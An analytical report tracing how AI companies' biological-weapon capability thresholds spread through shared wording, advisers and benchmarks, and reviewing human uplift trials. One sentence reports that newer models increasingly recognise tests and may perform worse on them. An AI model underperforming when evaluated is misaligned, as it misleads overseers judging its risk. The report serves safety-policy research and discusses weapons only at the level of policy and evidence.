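METR has written two drafts for developers to adapt. One of them, *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, is meant for companies whose models are still well behind the best. It has no date, but it cites a paper from 10 December 2024 and links to the August 2024 edition of METR's comparison of frameworks, which METR updated in March 2025. METR therefore probably finished the draft between December 2024 and March 2025, while companies were preparing frameworks for the Paris summit.

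The draft has two stages. In the first, a company fills in maximum scores on cheap public tests of general knowledge, mathematics, programming and laboratory protocols. While its models score below all of these maximums and it has not specially trained them on chemical or biological data, it only has to keep running the tests. If either condition stops holding, the company enters the second stage and must test for dangerous capabilities and have safeguards ready. METR left the second stage's biological threshold blank and referred readers in a footnote to a Carnegie Endowment paper for example definitions.

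The draft's introduction does describe the danger as a model that enables "a nontechnical expert" to develop, acquire or deploy a chemical or biological weapon. This looks like a slip for "technical non-expert", a term METR uses later in the same document. None of the eight thresholds repeats the slip, which would have been as clear a sign of copying as the reference to Mexico's legislature in Venezuela's tax law.

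METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is for frontier developers that want to follow the EU Code of Practice. METR released it into the public domain that August, with an editable version, so a company can reuse the text without crediting anyone. Its biological tier covers "expert-level, interactive guidance" that helps non-experts with weapons capable of killing more than 100 people. The tier relies partly on what other developers have determined about their own models. METR told developers they could choose other tiers.

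In November 2025 METR revised the draft to cover California's SB 53 and added a key showing which passages derive from the Code, from SB 53 or from neither. METR also added a warning that it did not believe the draft was state of the art or reduced risks to acceptable levels.

This second draft came too late to explain the eight thresholds, because seven of them were already public by April 2025, the date of METR's earliest version. The companies' frameworks probably partly influenced METR's draft, since METR names its own comparison of them as a secondary source. Amazon's threshold of February 2025 already contained the words "expert-level, interactive instruction", so a company that copies METR's tier today may be copying Amazon without knowing it.

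### G42 and xAI beside METR's draft

G42 says it built its framework "in collaboration with SaferAI and METR". SaferAI is a non-profit that assesses how AI companies manage risk. In its press release of 6 February 2025, G42 (2025) credited the two organisations with helping to shape its governance and risk mitigation, but not its thresholds.

| Subject | METR's pre-frontier draft | G42's framework |
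|---|---|---|
| Biology: non-experts | Enabling a "nontechnical expert" to develop, acquire or deploy a chemical or biological weapon | Enabling someone with only introductory biology experience to develop a biological weapon |
| Biology: experts | Helping experts develop a weapon of the highest severity | Helping to design novel weapons that could do much more damage |
| Cyberattacks | Disabling critical infrastructure at scale or finding high-value vulnerabilities | Automating powerful operations that could cause critical damage |
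| Automated AI research | A threshold for the company to define | No threshold, though autonomous operation may be added later |
| Outside checks | A yearly audit by an external organisation | An annual external review |

The comparison is consistent with the press release. The outside checks are nearly the same, while the thresholds share ideas but not wording. G42's passage on biology discusses biological design tools, specialised AI models for designing things like proteins. A footnote in METR's draft discusses them too, but none of the other biological thresholds in METR's comparison mentions them. The term is standard in biosecurity, though, so G42 could have got it from SaferAI or its own staff.

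xAI's draft of February 2025 is a closer match. As METR quotes it, xAI's draft had a table of biology tests, with each threshold given as "X%" plus an example value, and a column of reference scores. METR's draft has the same layout with blanks. The two biology tests that METR lists are among xAI's four, and both documents give the same human scores for them, 79% and 38.4%. Those figures presumably come from the tests' own publications, so they would mean little by themselves. Together with the layout and the choice of tests, they make a link very likely, although METR's draft might be the later of the two. xAI later replaced this table with its limit on answers to restricted questions.

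### The Carnegie paper as a common source

The paper in METR's footnote is *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024) by Holden Karnofsky, then a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment. It proposes six "tripwires", his word for capability thresholds. Karnofsky noted that companies had published their thresholds without explaining how they arrived at them, and he wanted to start a more open discussion.

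Karnofsky required each tripwire to connect to a plausible threat that would be hard to mitigate and might emerge fairly soon. The threat also had to carry a nontrivial chance of more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion. His basic biological tripwire is a model that can advise someone as well as a human expert could, giving them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. He imagined someone with a college education and moderate time and money, but no deep expertise. He focused on such people because they far outnumber those with both the expertise and the wish to make such a weapon.

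Several later texts resemble Karnofsky's paper. Karnofsky wrote of "novel, high-value vulnerabilities", and Amazon's cyber threshold, published two months later, covered discovering "new, high-value vulnerabilities". Amazon's biological threshold also combines interactive advice with expert-level quality, as Karnofsky's does. The 31 March version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) added a threshold for helping "moderately resourced state programs", a phrase Karnofsky had used in the singular.

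But Karnofsky also drew on the companies. He quoted the thresholds of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, based his threat models partly on conversations with corporate teams, and thanked people at all three companies. His tripwire for AI research includes a "dramatic acceleration" in progress, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) used those words in October, two months before his paper. Anthropic could also have been using the phrase about state programmes before he published it. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president, so he may have learned about the company's thinking in other ways.

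The paper is therefore a plausible source for Amazon's wording and for METR's draft, but it also repeated ideas already circulating among developers. It can't be why companies first focused on non-experts, since OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic and Anthropic had all done so before it appeared.

### How text reuse is measured

Researchers who look for copied text often begin by splitting each document into overlapping sequences of words. A sentence of 22 words contains 18 sequences of five words. Two writers are unlikely to produce the same five words in a row by chance, unless the words are a stock phrase.

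The Jaccard index, which Das and Guha used to compare government AI registers, scores the overlap between two texts from 0 to 1. It divides the number of different items the texts share by the number of different items found in either. Here the items are word sequences or single words.

An exact match between two texts ends wherever one of them has an extra word. Local alignment allows for such differences. It finds the stretches that match best, adding points for each matching word and subtracting points for each insertion, deletion or substitution. For example, Anthropic's October 2024 policy lists "discovering novel zero-day exploit chains, developing complex malware" among the cyber abilities it would investigate. (A zero-day is a software flaw that the defenders don't yet know about.) Microsoft's February 2025 framework has the same eight words in the same order, with an "or" after "chains".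 If each match adds 2 points and an insertion subtracts 1, this stretch scores 8 × 2 − 1 = 15, compared with 10 for the five words before the insertion alone.

Any biological threshold will contain words like "biological" and "weapon", so researchers give common terms less weight. One standard weight is log(*N*/*n*), where *N* is the number of documents and *n* is the number that contain the term. A term that appears in all eight thresholds gets a weight of log(8/8), which is zero. A phrase that all eight companies had copied would also get a weight of zero, so this method can miss widespread copying. A better method is to measure how common a phrase is in documents from outside the group, such as biosecurity papers from before the first framework.

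These methods work well on legislation. In *Copy, Paste, Legislate* (2019), *USA Today*, the *Arizona Republic* and the Center for Public Integrity compared nearly a million American state bills with model bills written by interest groups. They found at least 10,000 bills over eight years that were almost entirely copied, more than 2,100 of which became law. In *Tracing the Flow of Policy Ideas in Legislatures* (2015), Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp used local alignment to trace provisions of the 2010 American health reform to other bills. But bills are many pages long and a capability threshold is often a single sentence, so the methods have much less text to compare.

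There seems to be no systematic study of text reuse across safety frameworks. The closest is an Oxford comparison, described in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), which found that frameworks increasingly share a high-level structure but often differ in terminology and detail. The frameworks also generally don't refer to the wider literature on risk management, so it is an unlikely source of their similarities.

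### Four biological thresholds compared

The table below gives two of these measures for the thresholds of Anthropic, OpenAI, Magic and G42, as METR quoted them in December 2025. It covers only the part of each threshold about non-experts. It leaves out function words such as "the" and "with", and counts different forms of the same noun or verb as one word. The last five rows give other comparisons for reference.

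| Texts compared | Longest shared sequence | Shared content words | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | 2 words | 4 | 0.11 |
| Anthropic and Magic | 1 word | 1 | 0.03 |
| Anthropic and G42 | 1 word | 2 | 0.07 |
| OpenAI and Magic | 2 words | 3 | 0.08 |
| OpenAI and G42 | 1 word | 3 | 0.09 |
| Magic and G42 | 1 word | 1 | 0.03 |
| Anthropic's short and full statements of one threshold | 5 words | 11 | 0.61 |
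| OpenAI's 2023 and 2025 versions | 2 words | 8 | 0.24 |
| Google DeepMind's 2024 and February 2025 versions | 3 words | 4 | 0.15 |
| G42 and METR's pre-frontier draft | 2 words | 4 | 0.21 |
| G42 and OpenAI's 2023 version | 1 word | 4 | 0.15 |

None of the six pairs of companies shares a five-word sequence. Anthropic and OpenAI overlap most, sharing the words "basic", "technical", "background" and "create", but their index is only 0.11. None of the four companies copied another's current sentence largely intact.

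Copying followed by rewriting is much harder to rule out. OpenAI's staff surely had their 2023 threshold in front of them when they revised it, yet the two versions share no sequence longer than two words. Google DeepMind's threshold changed from helping "a non-expert" develop known biological threats to helping "a low-resourced actor" with scientific protocols. Its two versions score only a little higher than Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds do when compared with each other. Small differences in the index mean very little for texts this short, since one more shared word would have raised the score for Anthropic and OpenAI from 0.11 to 0.14.

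G42's scores show why common words should count for less. Its threshold looks closer to METR's draft than to OpenAI's 2023 version, but the words it shares with METR's draft are "enable", "develop", "biological" and "weapon", which could appear in almost any threshold of this kind. It shares a more distinctive pair, "introductory" and "biology", with OpenAI's version. OpenAI had given an introductory undergraduate biology course as its example of basic training, and G42 wrote of "introductory biology experience". G42 may still have got this wording through METR, whose August 2024 comparison covered OpenAI's framework.

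### The "basic technical background" in two frameworks

In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI used very similar words for the person a model might help. Anthropic's threshold concerned people with "basic technical backgrounds", and OpenAI's concerned anyone with "a basic relevant technical background". Anthropic used the phrase first, in its October 2024 policy and, in the singular, in *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) confirms that OpenAI adopted its version in April 2025, so OpenAI could have borrowed the phrase.

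Earlier versions make this less convincing. The table lists how each document described the person receiving help. The dates for the earliest frameworks come from *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024).

| Date | Document | Person receiving help |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic, version 1.0 | "non-state attackers" |
| December 2023 | OpenAI, beta version | Anyone with "basic training in a relevant field", such as an introductory undergraduate biology course |
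| May 2024 | Google DeepMind, first version | "a non-expert" |
| July 2024 | Magic | "a non-expert malicious actor" |
| October 2024 | Anthropic, version 2.0 | People with "basic technical backgrounds", such as undergraduate STEM degrees |
| February 2025 | G42 | Someone with "only introductory biology experience" |
| March 2025 | Anthropic, version 2.1 | Same as October 2024 |
| April 2025 | OpenAI, version 2 | Anyone with "a basic relevant technical background" |

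OpenAI's 2023 text already had "anyone with", "basic" and "relevant". The only new words in its 2025 description are "technical background", an ordinary way to describe education. If either company borrowed from the other, it is at least as likely to have been Anthropic. Anthropic's first policy did not single out novices, and its second described someone with basic training and gave an undergraduate example in brackets, as OpenAI had done ten months earlier.

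Publication dates also don't show when people at one company first heard another's phrase. Anthropic's October 2024 policy says its choice of capabilities drew on commissioned research, outside experts, and conversations with other companies through the Frontier Model Forum. OpenAI is also a member, so the phrase could have come up there before either company published it. Both could also have picked it up from the same biosecurity specialists.

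The Frontier Model Forum's definition describes a model "capable of significantly enabling" people with limited scientific expertise, and Google DeepMind's 2024 threshold begins with the same four words. The Forum's list of actions (obtain, produce or deploy) matches the one in the full statement of Anthropic's threshold. The Forum seems to have assembled its definition from its members' texts, which supports the view that it mostly recorded an existing consensus.

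### Microsoft's framework and OpenAI's beta

Microsoft's biological thresholds contain a much stronger match than "technical background". In December 2023, OpenAI's most severe level included a model that enables an expert "to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector". Microsoft's most severe level, published in February 2025, includes helping an expert "to develop a highly dangerous novel threat". The two texts share seven words in a row, and the levels around that phrase also match.

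| Level | OpenAI, December 2023 | Microsoft, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| High | Enables an expert to develop a novel threat, *or* helps someone with basic training create a CBRN threat | Helps an expert develop and deliver a novel threat, *or* helps a medium-skilled person develop and deliver a known one |
| Critical | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, *or* helps anyone create a known one, *or* carries out the whole process without human intervention | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous novel threat, *or* greatly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled person to develop and deliver a known one |

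Both companies pair an expert with a novel threat and a less skilled person with a more ordinary one. As severity rises, the expert's threat becomes more dangerous and the other person becomes less skilled. The companies also use the same four names for their levels, from low to critical. A company working alone could have come up with any one of these features, but the combination is hard to explain without a connection. Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI, so its staff may have had access to more than the published text.

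Besides sharing words with Anthropic's, Microsoft's cyber thresholds refer to executing novel strategies "against hardened targets", as OpenAI's 2023 text does. Microsoft seems to have read at least two earlier frameworks closely and reused parts of both. Imitation explains this better than the Forum's guidance does, since the guidance had no such wording, though Microsoft may also have checked what it reused.

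### What a shared phrase is worth

A likelihood ratio gives a way to compare these matches. It asks how much more probable a shared phrase would be if two texts were linked than if they were not:

likelihood ratio = P(shared phrase | linked) ÷ P(shared phrase | not linked)

Multiplying the prior odds of a link by this ratio gives the new odds. For example, someone who thinks, before comparing the wording, that there is a 20% chance that one company's threshold is linked to another's has prior odds of 1 to 4. The probabilities in the table are invented for illustration.

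| Shared phrase | Probability if linked | Probability if not linked | Likelihood ratio | New probability of a link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "technical background" | 30% | 15% | 2 | 33% |
| "to develop a highly dangerous novel threat" | 20% | 0.1% | 200 | 98% |

Shared wording is strong evidence of a link between two companies' safety frameworks only if it would rarely appear without one. An ordinary phrase is weak evidence, because people who had never read the other framework would often use it too. A long shared phrase is much stronger evidence, even though most companies with a link would not have kept the exact words.

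The 98% estimate is too high if someone found the phrase by searching every framework for matches. Nine frameworks with capability thresholds make 36 pairs. If each pair had a 0.1% chance of sharing a given phrase by accident, the chance of at least one accidental match would be about 3.5% (1 − 0.999^36), and a search would cover thousands of phrases. This objection is weaker for Microsoft's framework because it has several matches with the same OpenAI document, and coincidence would have to explain all of them.

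Even a high ratio doesn't show which way the influence ran. The shared phrase about state programmes makes a link between Karnofsky and Anthropic likely, but it doesn't show which of them used it first.

### Borrowed ideas and checked copies

A company can borrow a threshold without copying its wording. Its staff might read a rival's framework, decide that novices are the right people to worry about, and later write a new definition, which lawyers then adapt to the company's own terms. Magic published its threshold two months after Google DeepMind's and seven months after OpenAI's. It could have taken the idea from either and left little trace in its wording apart from "non-expert". The low scores for Magic and G42 are therefore weak evidence that they worked independently.

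Copied wording doesn't prove that nobody thought about it. Anthropic hoped its policy would be "a prototype for other companies", and a company can test a prototype it adopts. Microsoft changed several things in the passages that resemble OpenAI's. OpenAI's text required a model to *enable* an expert to develop a novel threat, while Microsoft's requires only a "meaningful uplift" to the expert's ability, which a model could reach sooner. Microsoft also added delivery of the weapon and left out OpenAI's case of a model that completes the whole process unaided, so somebody at Microsoft evidently considered those points. Microsoft kept the focus on less skilled people, and it is unclear from the text alone whether its staff examined the reasons for it.

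## The shared evidence behind biological thresholds

A company checking the reasons behind a rival's biological threshold would have found little to examine. In its May 2025 brief, the Frontier Model Forum described when help to low-skilled attackers becomes critical and referred readers to three works for similar discussions: a 2023 paper by the biosecurity researcher Jonas Sandbrink, a 2024 article in *Science*, and a 2024 experiment on attack planning that was run by RAND, an American research organisation. The experiment found no significant effect.

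Evidence could help establish whether a capable model makes a novice dangerous, how much help is too much, and whether a particular model gives that much. Researchers have mostly studied the danger itself and tested particular models. They have measured very little that shows how much help is too much, which a developer has to decide when it writes a threshold.

### A short list of studies

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) lists eleven studies with human participants, dated 2023 to 2026. AI developers ran six of them: Anthropic ran three, Amazon two (including Gupta and colleagues' own) and OpenAI one. Only four date from before 2025.

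As Karnofsky noted, the frameworks mostly don't explain the choice of threshold. Developers' evidence therefore appears mainly in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. These rely on benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) and trials with people.

Model developers repeatedly use two benchmarks, the Virology Capabilities Test and LAB-Bench. The first, from the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, measures the ability to troubleshoot practical virology. The second covers biological research tasks, such as following laboratory protocols. Outside researchers use them too. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested novices in a real laboratory, and *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on digital problems.

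| Evidence | Kind | Who uses or cites it |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbrink, 2023 | Argument | Frontier Model Forum, Anterola and colleagues, Hong and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues |
| RAND, 2024 | Experiment | Frontier Model Forum, METR, Anterola and colleagues, Gupta and colleagues |
| OpenAI, 2024 | Experiment | Gupta and colleagues, Hong and colleagues |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Benchmark | OpenAI, Anthropic, Hong and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues |
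| LAB-Bench | Benchmark | Anthropic, OpenAI (its ProtocolQA section), Hong and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues |

A citation doesn't show how much a source influenced a decision, and outsiders can rarely tell from the system cards either. According to Gupta and colleagues, an earlier review found that no company's model report met a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests.

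### Thresholds before experiments

The table sets the first thresholds of the eight companies, and two later revisions, beside the evidence available at the time.

| Date | Biological thresholds | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | | Sandbrink's paper; a classroom exercise with chatbots |
| September 2023 | Anthropic, version 1.0 | |
| December 2023 | OpenAI, beta version | |
| January 2024 | | RAND's and OpenAI's trials |
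| May 2024 | Google DeepMind | |
| July 2024 | Magic | LAB-Bench |
| October 2024 | Anthropic, version 2.0 | |
| February 2025 | Amazon, G42, Meta, Microsoft | |
| April 2025 | OpenAI, version 2 | Virology Capabilities Test |
| May 2025 | | Anthropic's trials with Claude Opus 4 |
| February 2026 | | Hong and colleagues; Zhang and colleagues |
| July 2026 | | Gupta and colleagues |

RAND and OpenAI published the first controlled trials four months after Anthropic's first framework and a month after OpenAI's, so those trials can't have set the earliest thresholds. The gap between framework and evidence may have been smaller inside OpenAI, which was probably already running or planning its trial when it wrote its beta framework.

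Google DeepMind and Magic could have read both trials before writing their thresholds, but they could not have worked out from the results where to set them. Finding that a current model gives little help does not show how much help would be too much. If anything, the results were a reason to worry less about novices, yet both companies singled out non-experts.

The remaining evidence is reasoning and expert opinion. In the classroom exercise of June 2023, non-scientists obtained information relevant to biological misuse from chatbots. The exercise had no control group, so it could not show what the same people would have found with a search engine. In a paper that same month, Sandbrink proposed, as Anterola and colleagues summarise it, that language models mainly lower the information barrier to misuse, while specialised biological design tools affect the design of the agents themselves.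 If that is right, chatbots most help people who lack the information.

OpenAI's framework of December 2023 has separate conditions for novices and experts, which fits this division quite well, though OpenAI's staff or advisers could easily have reached it without the paper. Anthropic's first policy also came out after the paper but didn't single out novices, so the argument evidently didn't lead every developer directly to separate conditions.

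Experts therefore probably helped developers decide whom to worry about, but they had no measured amount of help at which a novice becomes dangerous.

### The trials of 2024 and 2025

RAND had 15 teams plan a biological attack, randomly assigning some to use the internet alone and others to also use a language model from the summer of 2023. The two groups' plans did not differ significantly in viability (*p* = 0.64), meaning that if the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 64% of the time.

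OpenAI recruited 50 experts and 50 students and compared participants using GPT-4 and the internet with participants using the internet alone. Those with GPT-4 were at best slightly more accurate, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). The gain was not significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of outcomes it tested. Such corrections are sensible because a study that tests ten outcomes at the usual 5% level has about a 40% chance of at least one false positive (1 − 0.95^10), but they also make a modest real effect easier to miss.

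Gupta and colleagues list several smaller trials from the same period:

| Trial | Participants | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | 30 experts in three groups | CBRN tasks with Claude 3 | No significant uplift |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 8 people | Laboratory work | No evidence of uplift |
| Independent pilot, 2025 | 10 people in two groups | Laboratory work | Trend in favour of the model, but too few people to tell |
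| Anthropic, 2025 | 8–10 people per group | Mainly biological planning | 2.53 times the unaided score with Claude Opus 4, 1.70 times with Claude Sonnet 4 |

The 2.53 figure for Opus 4 and the 1.82 that Anterola and colleagues give for the same model probably come from different trials. The lower figure concerns protocols that experts wrote, while Zhang and colleagues describe trials in which Anthropic tested novices on acquiring a biological weapon. Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Opus 4 partly because of those novice trials. But each group had ten people or fewer, so one or two unusually good participants could change the ratio considerably.

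Old results can also stay in use after newer models have replaced the ones tested. Anterola and colleagues' table of models places RAND's finding beside GPT-4o, which OpenAI had not released when RAND ran its exercise, so a reader could easily mistake the finding for a separate test of a newer model.

### Novices in the laboratory

In the summer of 2025, Hong and colleagues, most of them at the research group Active Site, ran the largest trial of hands-on work. They recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the usual safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a laboratory virus in place of a dangerous one.

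Only 4 of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). The model group did somewhat better on most individual tasks. For example, 68.8% of the model group succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. In an analysis they had not planned beforehand, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that models make success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that models reduce the chance of success, to 2.62.

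So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The team had expected success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the observed rates, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Outside experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) were also too optimistic, expecting 12% without models and 27% with them. This is a reason to be careful with thresholds that rest largely on expert judgement, though it doesn't show that experts were wrong to worry about novices in 2023.

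The digital trial had a very different result. Zhang and colleagues, from SecureBio, the data company Scale AI and two universities, gave 57 novices biology problems that could take up to 13 hours. Models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds, and accuracy rose by a factor of roughly 3.5. Novices with models beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores.

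One explanation for the difference is tacit knowledge, the know-how that people get from practice rather than from instructions. Participants in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because it let them watch someone do the work. But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, report that poor advice from the models also contributed. Their team, from SecureBio and RAND, examined the participants' chats and notebooks for a task that involved joining pieces of DNA.

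The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as choosing the right materials, but many of them had requested several pieces, only some of which were correct. According to the notebooks, 27 people used the wrong pieces in their last attempt and four used the wrong method. That left 29 who could have succeeded, and 12 of them (41%) did. Some of the others might still have failed with good advice. The 2026 models that the team examined no longer made several of the mistakes, so a trial with current models could plausibly find more uplift.

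Laboratory inexperience may also be a weaker barrier to misuse than people assume. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, based on their team's laboratory experience, that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills. The high success rate in growing cells, even without a model, is consistent with this. But the trial supplied a working laboratory and the materials, which an attacker would have to obtain.

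Developers' own recent trials have found less uplift in biology. Gupta and colleagues had 139 people plan a biological attack in a fictional scenario, as part of a larger trial covering all four kinds of CBRN weapon. Experts scored the plans without knowing which ones involved a model. The model gave material uplift only for radiological weapons, and biology caused the least concern. After Amazon added safeguards, the model no longer met the criteria when retested.

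Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a smaller trial. Ten novices planned with an early version of Beam, and ten with Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model. Nine of the Beam group and eight of the Kimi group scored zero. Because the trial compared two models with each other, it could not measure how much either one helped beyond internet access alone. Reflection says the result is not statistically significant and has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

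The danger to the public therefore looks real enough to investigate, but nobody has shown how large it is. Models clearly help novices with digital biology. For laboratory work, the best evidence comes from 2025 models and is compatible with either no help or more than a doubling.

### How much help is too much

Even a precise estimate of uplift would not determine where to set the threshold, because developers have left "significant" help undefined. To define it, they would need to know how many people might attempt an attack, how often attempts would succeed without the model, and how much risk is acceptable.

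Gupta and colleagues were unusually explicit in trying to quantify "material uplift." An improvement in part of the plan counted as material only if it was statistically significant, amounted to at least 10% of the scoring scale, and appeared both when people planned from scratch and when they revised an existing plan. To reach the overall threshold, the model had to give expert-level instructions in at least 10% of the cases that experts rated, and its help had to make attacks sufficiently reliable.

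The reliability figure for biology comes from a database of 89 biological plots whose perpetrators apparently meant to release an agent. About 26% of these (23) led to the use of one. Plans therefore had to have an average chance of at least 26% of delivering the weapon, as judged by both technical and operational experts. The technical experts gave the model-assisted biological plans an average chance of 7%.

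This makes the test repeatable, but it can give an odd answer. A model that raised a novice's chance of delivering a weapon from 1% to 20% would not meet the reliability criterion, even though it made success twenty times as likely. Past plots also varied greatly in method and ambition, so it isn't obvious that their success rate should set the limit for help from a model. The 10% requirement for expert-level instructions came from discussions with experts, so it too rests on judgement, although giving a number makes that judgement explicit.

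The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* connects uplift to harm. Its forecasters expected the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak to be twice as high if a future repeat of the laboratory trial found a fivefold uplift. Developers could use such an estimate to choose a threshold if they also decided how large an increase in risk to accept. But all eight companies had published their thresholds by April 2025, before the laboratory trial began.

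The same exercise shows how shared evidence can produce agreement. After the forecasters saw the trial's results and each other's forecasts, their estimates of biological risk moved into a noticeably narrower range. Both the results and the other forecasts may have contributed, and the narrowing alone doesn't show how much each did.

### One benchmark behind several determinations

Developers can reach the same conclusion about their models because they use the same test. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic each want to know whether a new model can troubleshoot laboratory work better than a virologist. If both use the Virology Capabilities Test, they compare their models with the same expert score of about 22%. Leading models now score about 52%, so both companies would conclude that their models outperform experts. Both conclusions would depend on the same questions and the same group of virologists.

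Zhang and colleagues explain that for each question behind that expert score, participants had to identify which of 4 to 10 statements were true. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues. Misjudging one statement made the whole answer wrong.

This scoring can make the gap look larger. If someone judges each statement correctly with probability *q*, independently of the others, their chance of getting all six statements in a question right is *q*^6. An expert who was right about 78% of statements would score about 23% on the test, and a model that was right about 90% would score about 53%. A 12-point gap in accuracy on individual statements would therefore become a 30-point gap in test scores. The real statements are not independent, so this is only an illustration.

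A mistake in the baseline would affect every company that used it. If virologists would score 45% with a full day and a colleague to consult, OpenAI and Anthropic would both wrongly judge a model scoring 40% to be better than an expert. A problem with the questions would also affect every company that used them. Zhang and colleagues report that some participants found LAB-Bench questions posted in full online. Developers could unknowingly have included such questions in their training data, which would inflate several companies' scores at once.

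The laboratory trial suggests that this kind of shared error is a practical concern. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). Hong and colleagues chose the models for their trial partly because of their scores on the Virology Capabilities Test, ProtocolQA and a benchmark of cloning scenarios. Yet in the trial's cloning task, the models often gave participants wrong sequences and materials. Hong and colleagues suspect that experts can phrase technical questions well and recognise a bad answer, while novices often can't. Companies that used the scores to estimate how much the models help novices would all have overestimated it.

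Shared tests could also make several companies' models look safer than they are. Most benchmarks ask a question once, whereas an attacker could talk to several models for weeks, ask follow-up questions and compare their answers. Anterola and colleagues add that newer models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them and may perform worse as a result, which could affect trials with people as well as benchmarks.

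Developers can also reach the same conclusion because a test has become too easy. OpenAI acknowledges that its long-form questions about biological threats are saturated, meaning that models score too high for the questions to be used to distinguish them. When every leading model scores near the maximum, no company can use the questions to rule out that its model has reached the threshold, even if the models differ widely.

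### Too little evidence for a number

In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues tried to calculate a minimum biological threshold that all developers could share. They started from a standard formula:

risk = number of attempts per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

The probability that a multi-stage attack succeeds is the product of each stage's probability of success, given success at the earlier stages. Researchers have found that biology lacks the data to estimate any of these probabilities. Sophisticated biological attacks have been too rare for analysts to count attempts or observe how often a whole attack succeeds. In cybersecurity, by contrast, analysts can draw on breach reports and on simulated attacks that models complete from beginning to end.

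Experts can estimate the missing probabilities, but nobody can check the estimates against attacks that never happened. Anterola and colleagues therefore concluded that they could not yet set a defensible number, but they described what one might look like. Experts would estimate a model's uplift at each stage, and a simulation would combine their estimates and uncertainty. The threshold would apply if the overall uplift passed a figure chosen in advance, such as a doubling, at the 90th percentile of the simulated results, and if the uplift came mainly from the physical and hands-on stages, where attackers are most likely to fail.

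That last condition is debatable. Suppose a hypothetical attack has three stages, with a 20% chance of success for planning, 5% for laboratory work and 10% for release, giving an overall chance of 0.1%. If a model raised the planning figure to 80%, the overall chance would rise to 0.4%. That is still low, as Anterola and colleagues emphasise, but it is four times higher than before. Whether help with planning matters therefore depends on whether the threshold concerns the increase in risk or its final level, which their formula doesn't specify.

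They may also slightly overstate the lack of evidence. They say there are no estimates yet of uplift at the hands-on stages, but they don't cite the laboratory trial, which measured some of the relevant skills. The trial would not have given them a firm number, because its range of 0.74 to 2.62 includes values below and above a doubling. It also didn't cover acquiring materials or releasing a weapon.

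A developer can justify precautions without a number. Bengio and colleagues had made the general case five months earlier by describing an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive evidence can leave people exposed to serious harm. In 2025, several companies used similar reasoning when they added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. OpenAI, for example, treated GPT-5 as having reached its High threshold, though the company said it had no definitive evidence that the model had done so.

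If safeguards cost *C* and an attack would cause harm *L*, the safeguards are worth having when they reduce the probability of an attack by more than *C*/*L*. If the harm would be 10,000 times the cost, a reduction of more than 0.01 percentage points is enough. Experts could therefore disagree about whether the safeguards would reduce the probability by 0.1 or 1 percentage point and still agree that they are worth having.

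Precaution works less well for deciding what to do next. A company may have to choose between adding another filter, restricting a model to approved biologists and not releasing it at all. These options impose very different burdens, including on legitimate researchers, so the size of the risk matters. If tests can't show that any leading model is below the lower threshold, that threshold no longer separates the more dangerous models from the less dangerous. Developers then have to rely on their thresholds for models that can help experts.

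Anterola and colleagues point out that many evaluations concentrate on novices, so progress toward those higher thresholds is hard to track. They also found no published evaluation that put OpenAI's Critical biological threshold into practice. Some evidence about trained people comes from actual use. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases, disclosed by Anthropic in September 2026, in which scientists used Claude for worrying biological research.

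## Shared evaluators, contractors and advisers

Developers that share benchmarks often share outside evaluators too. These evaluators probably helped to spread the general design of safety frameworks, and they have a growing influence on determinations, but there is little sign that they produced the biological threshold for non-expert uplift. METR is the most obvious candidate, because it has worked in some capacity with six of the eight developers that have this threshold. However, it mostly studies AI agents, and developers' thresholds are less alike in that field than in biology.

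### Who works for whom

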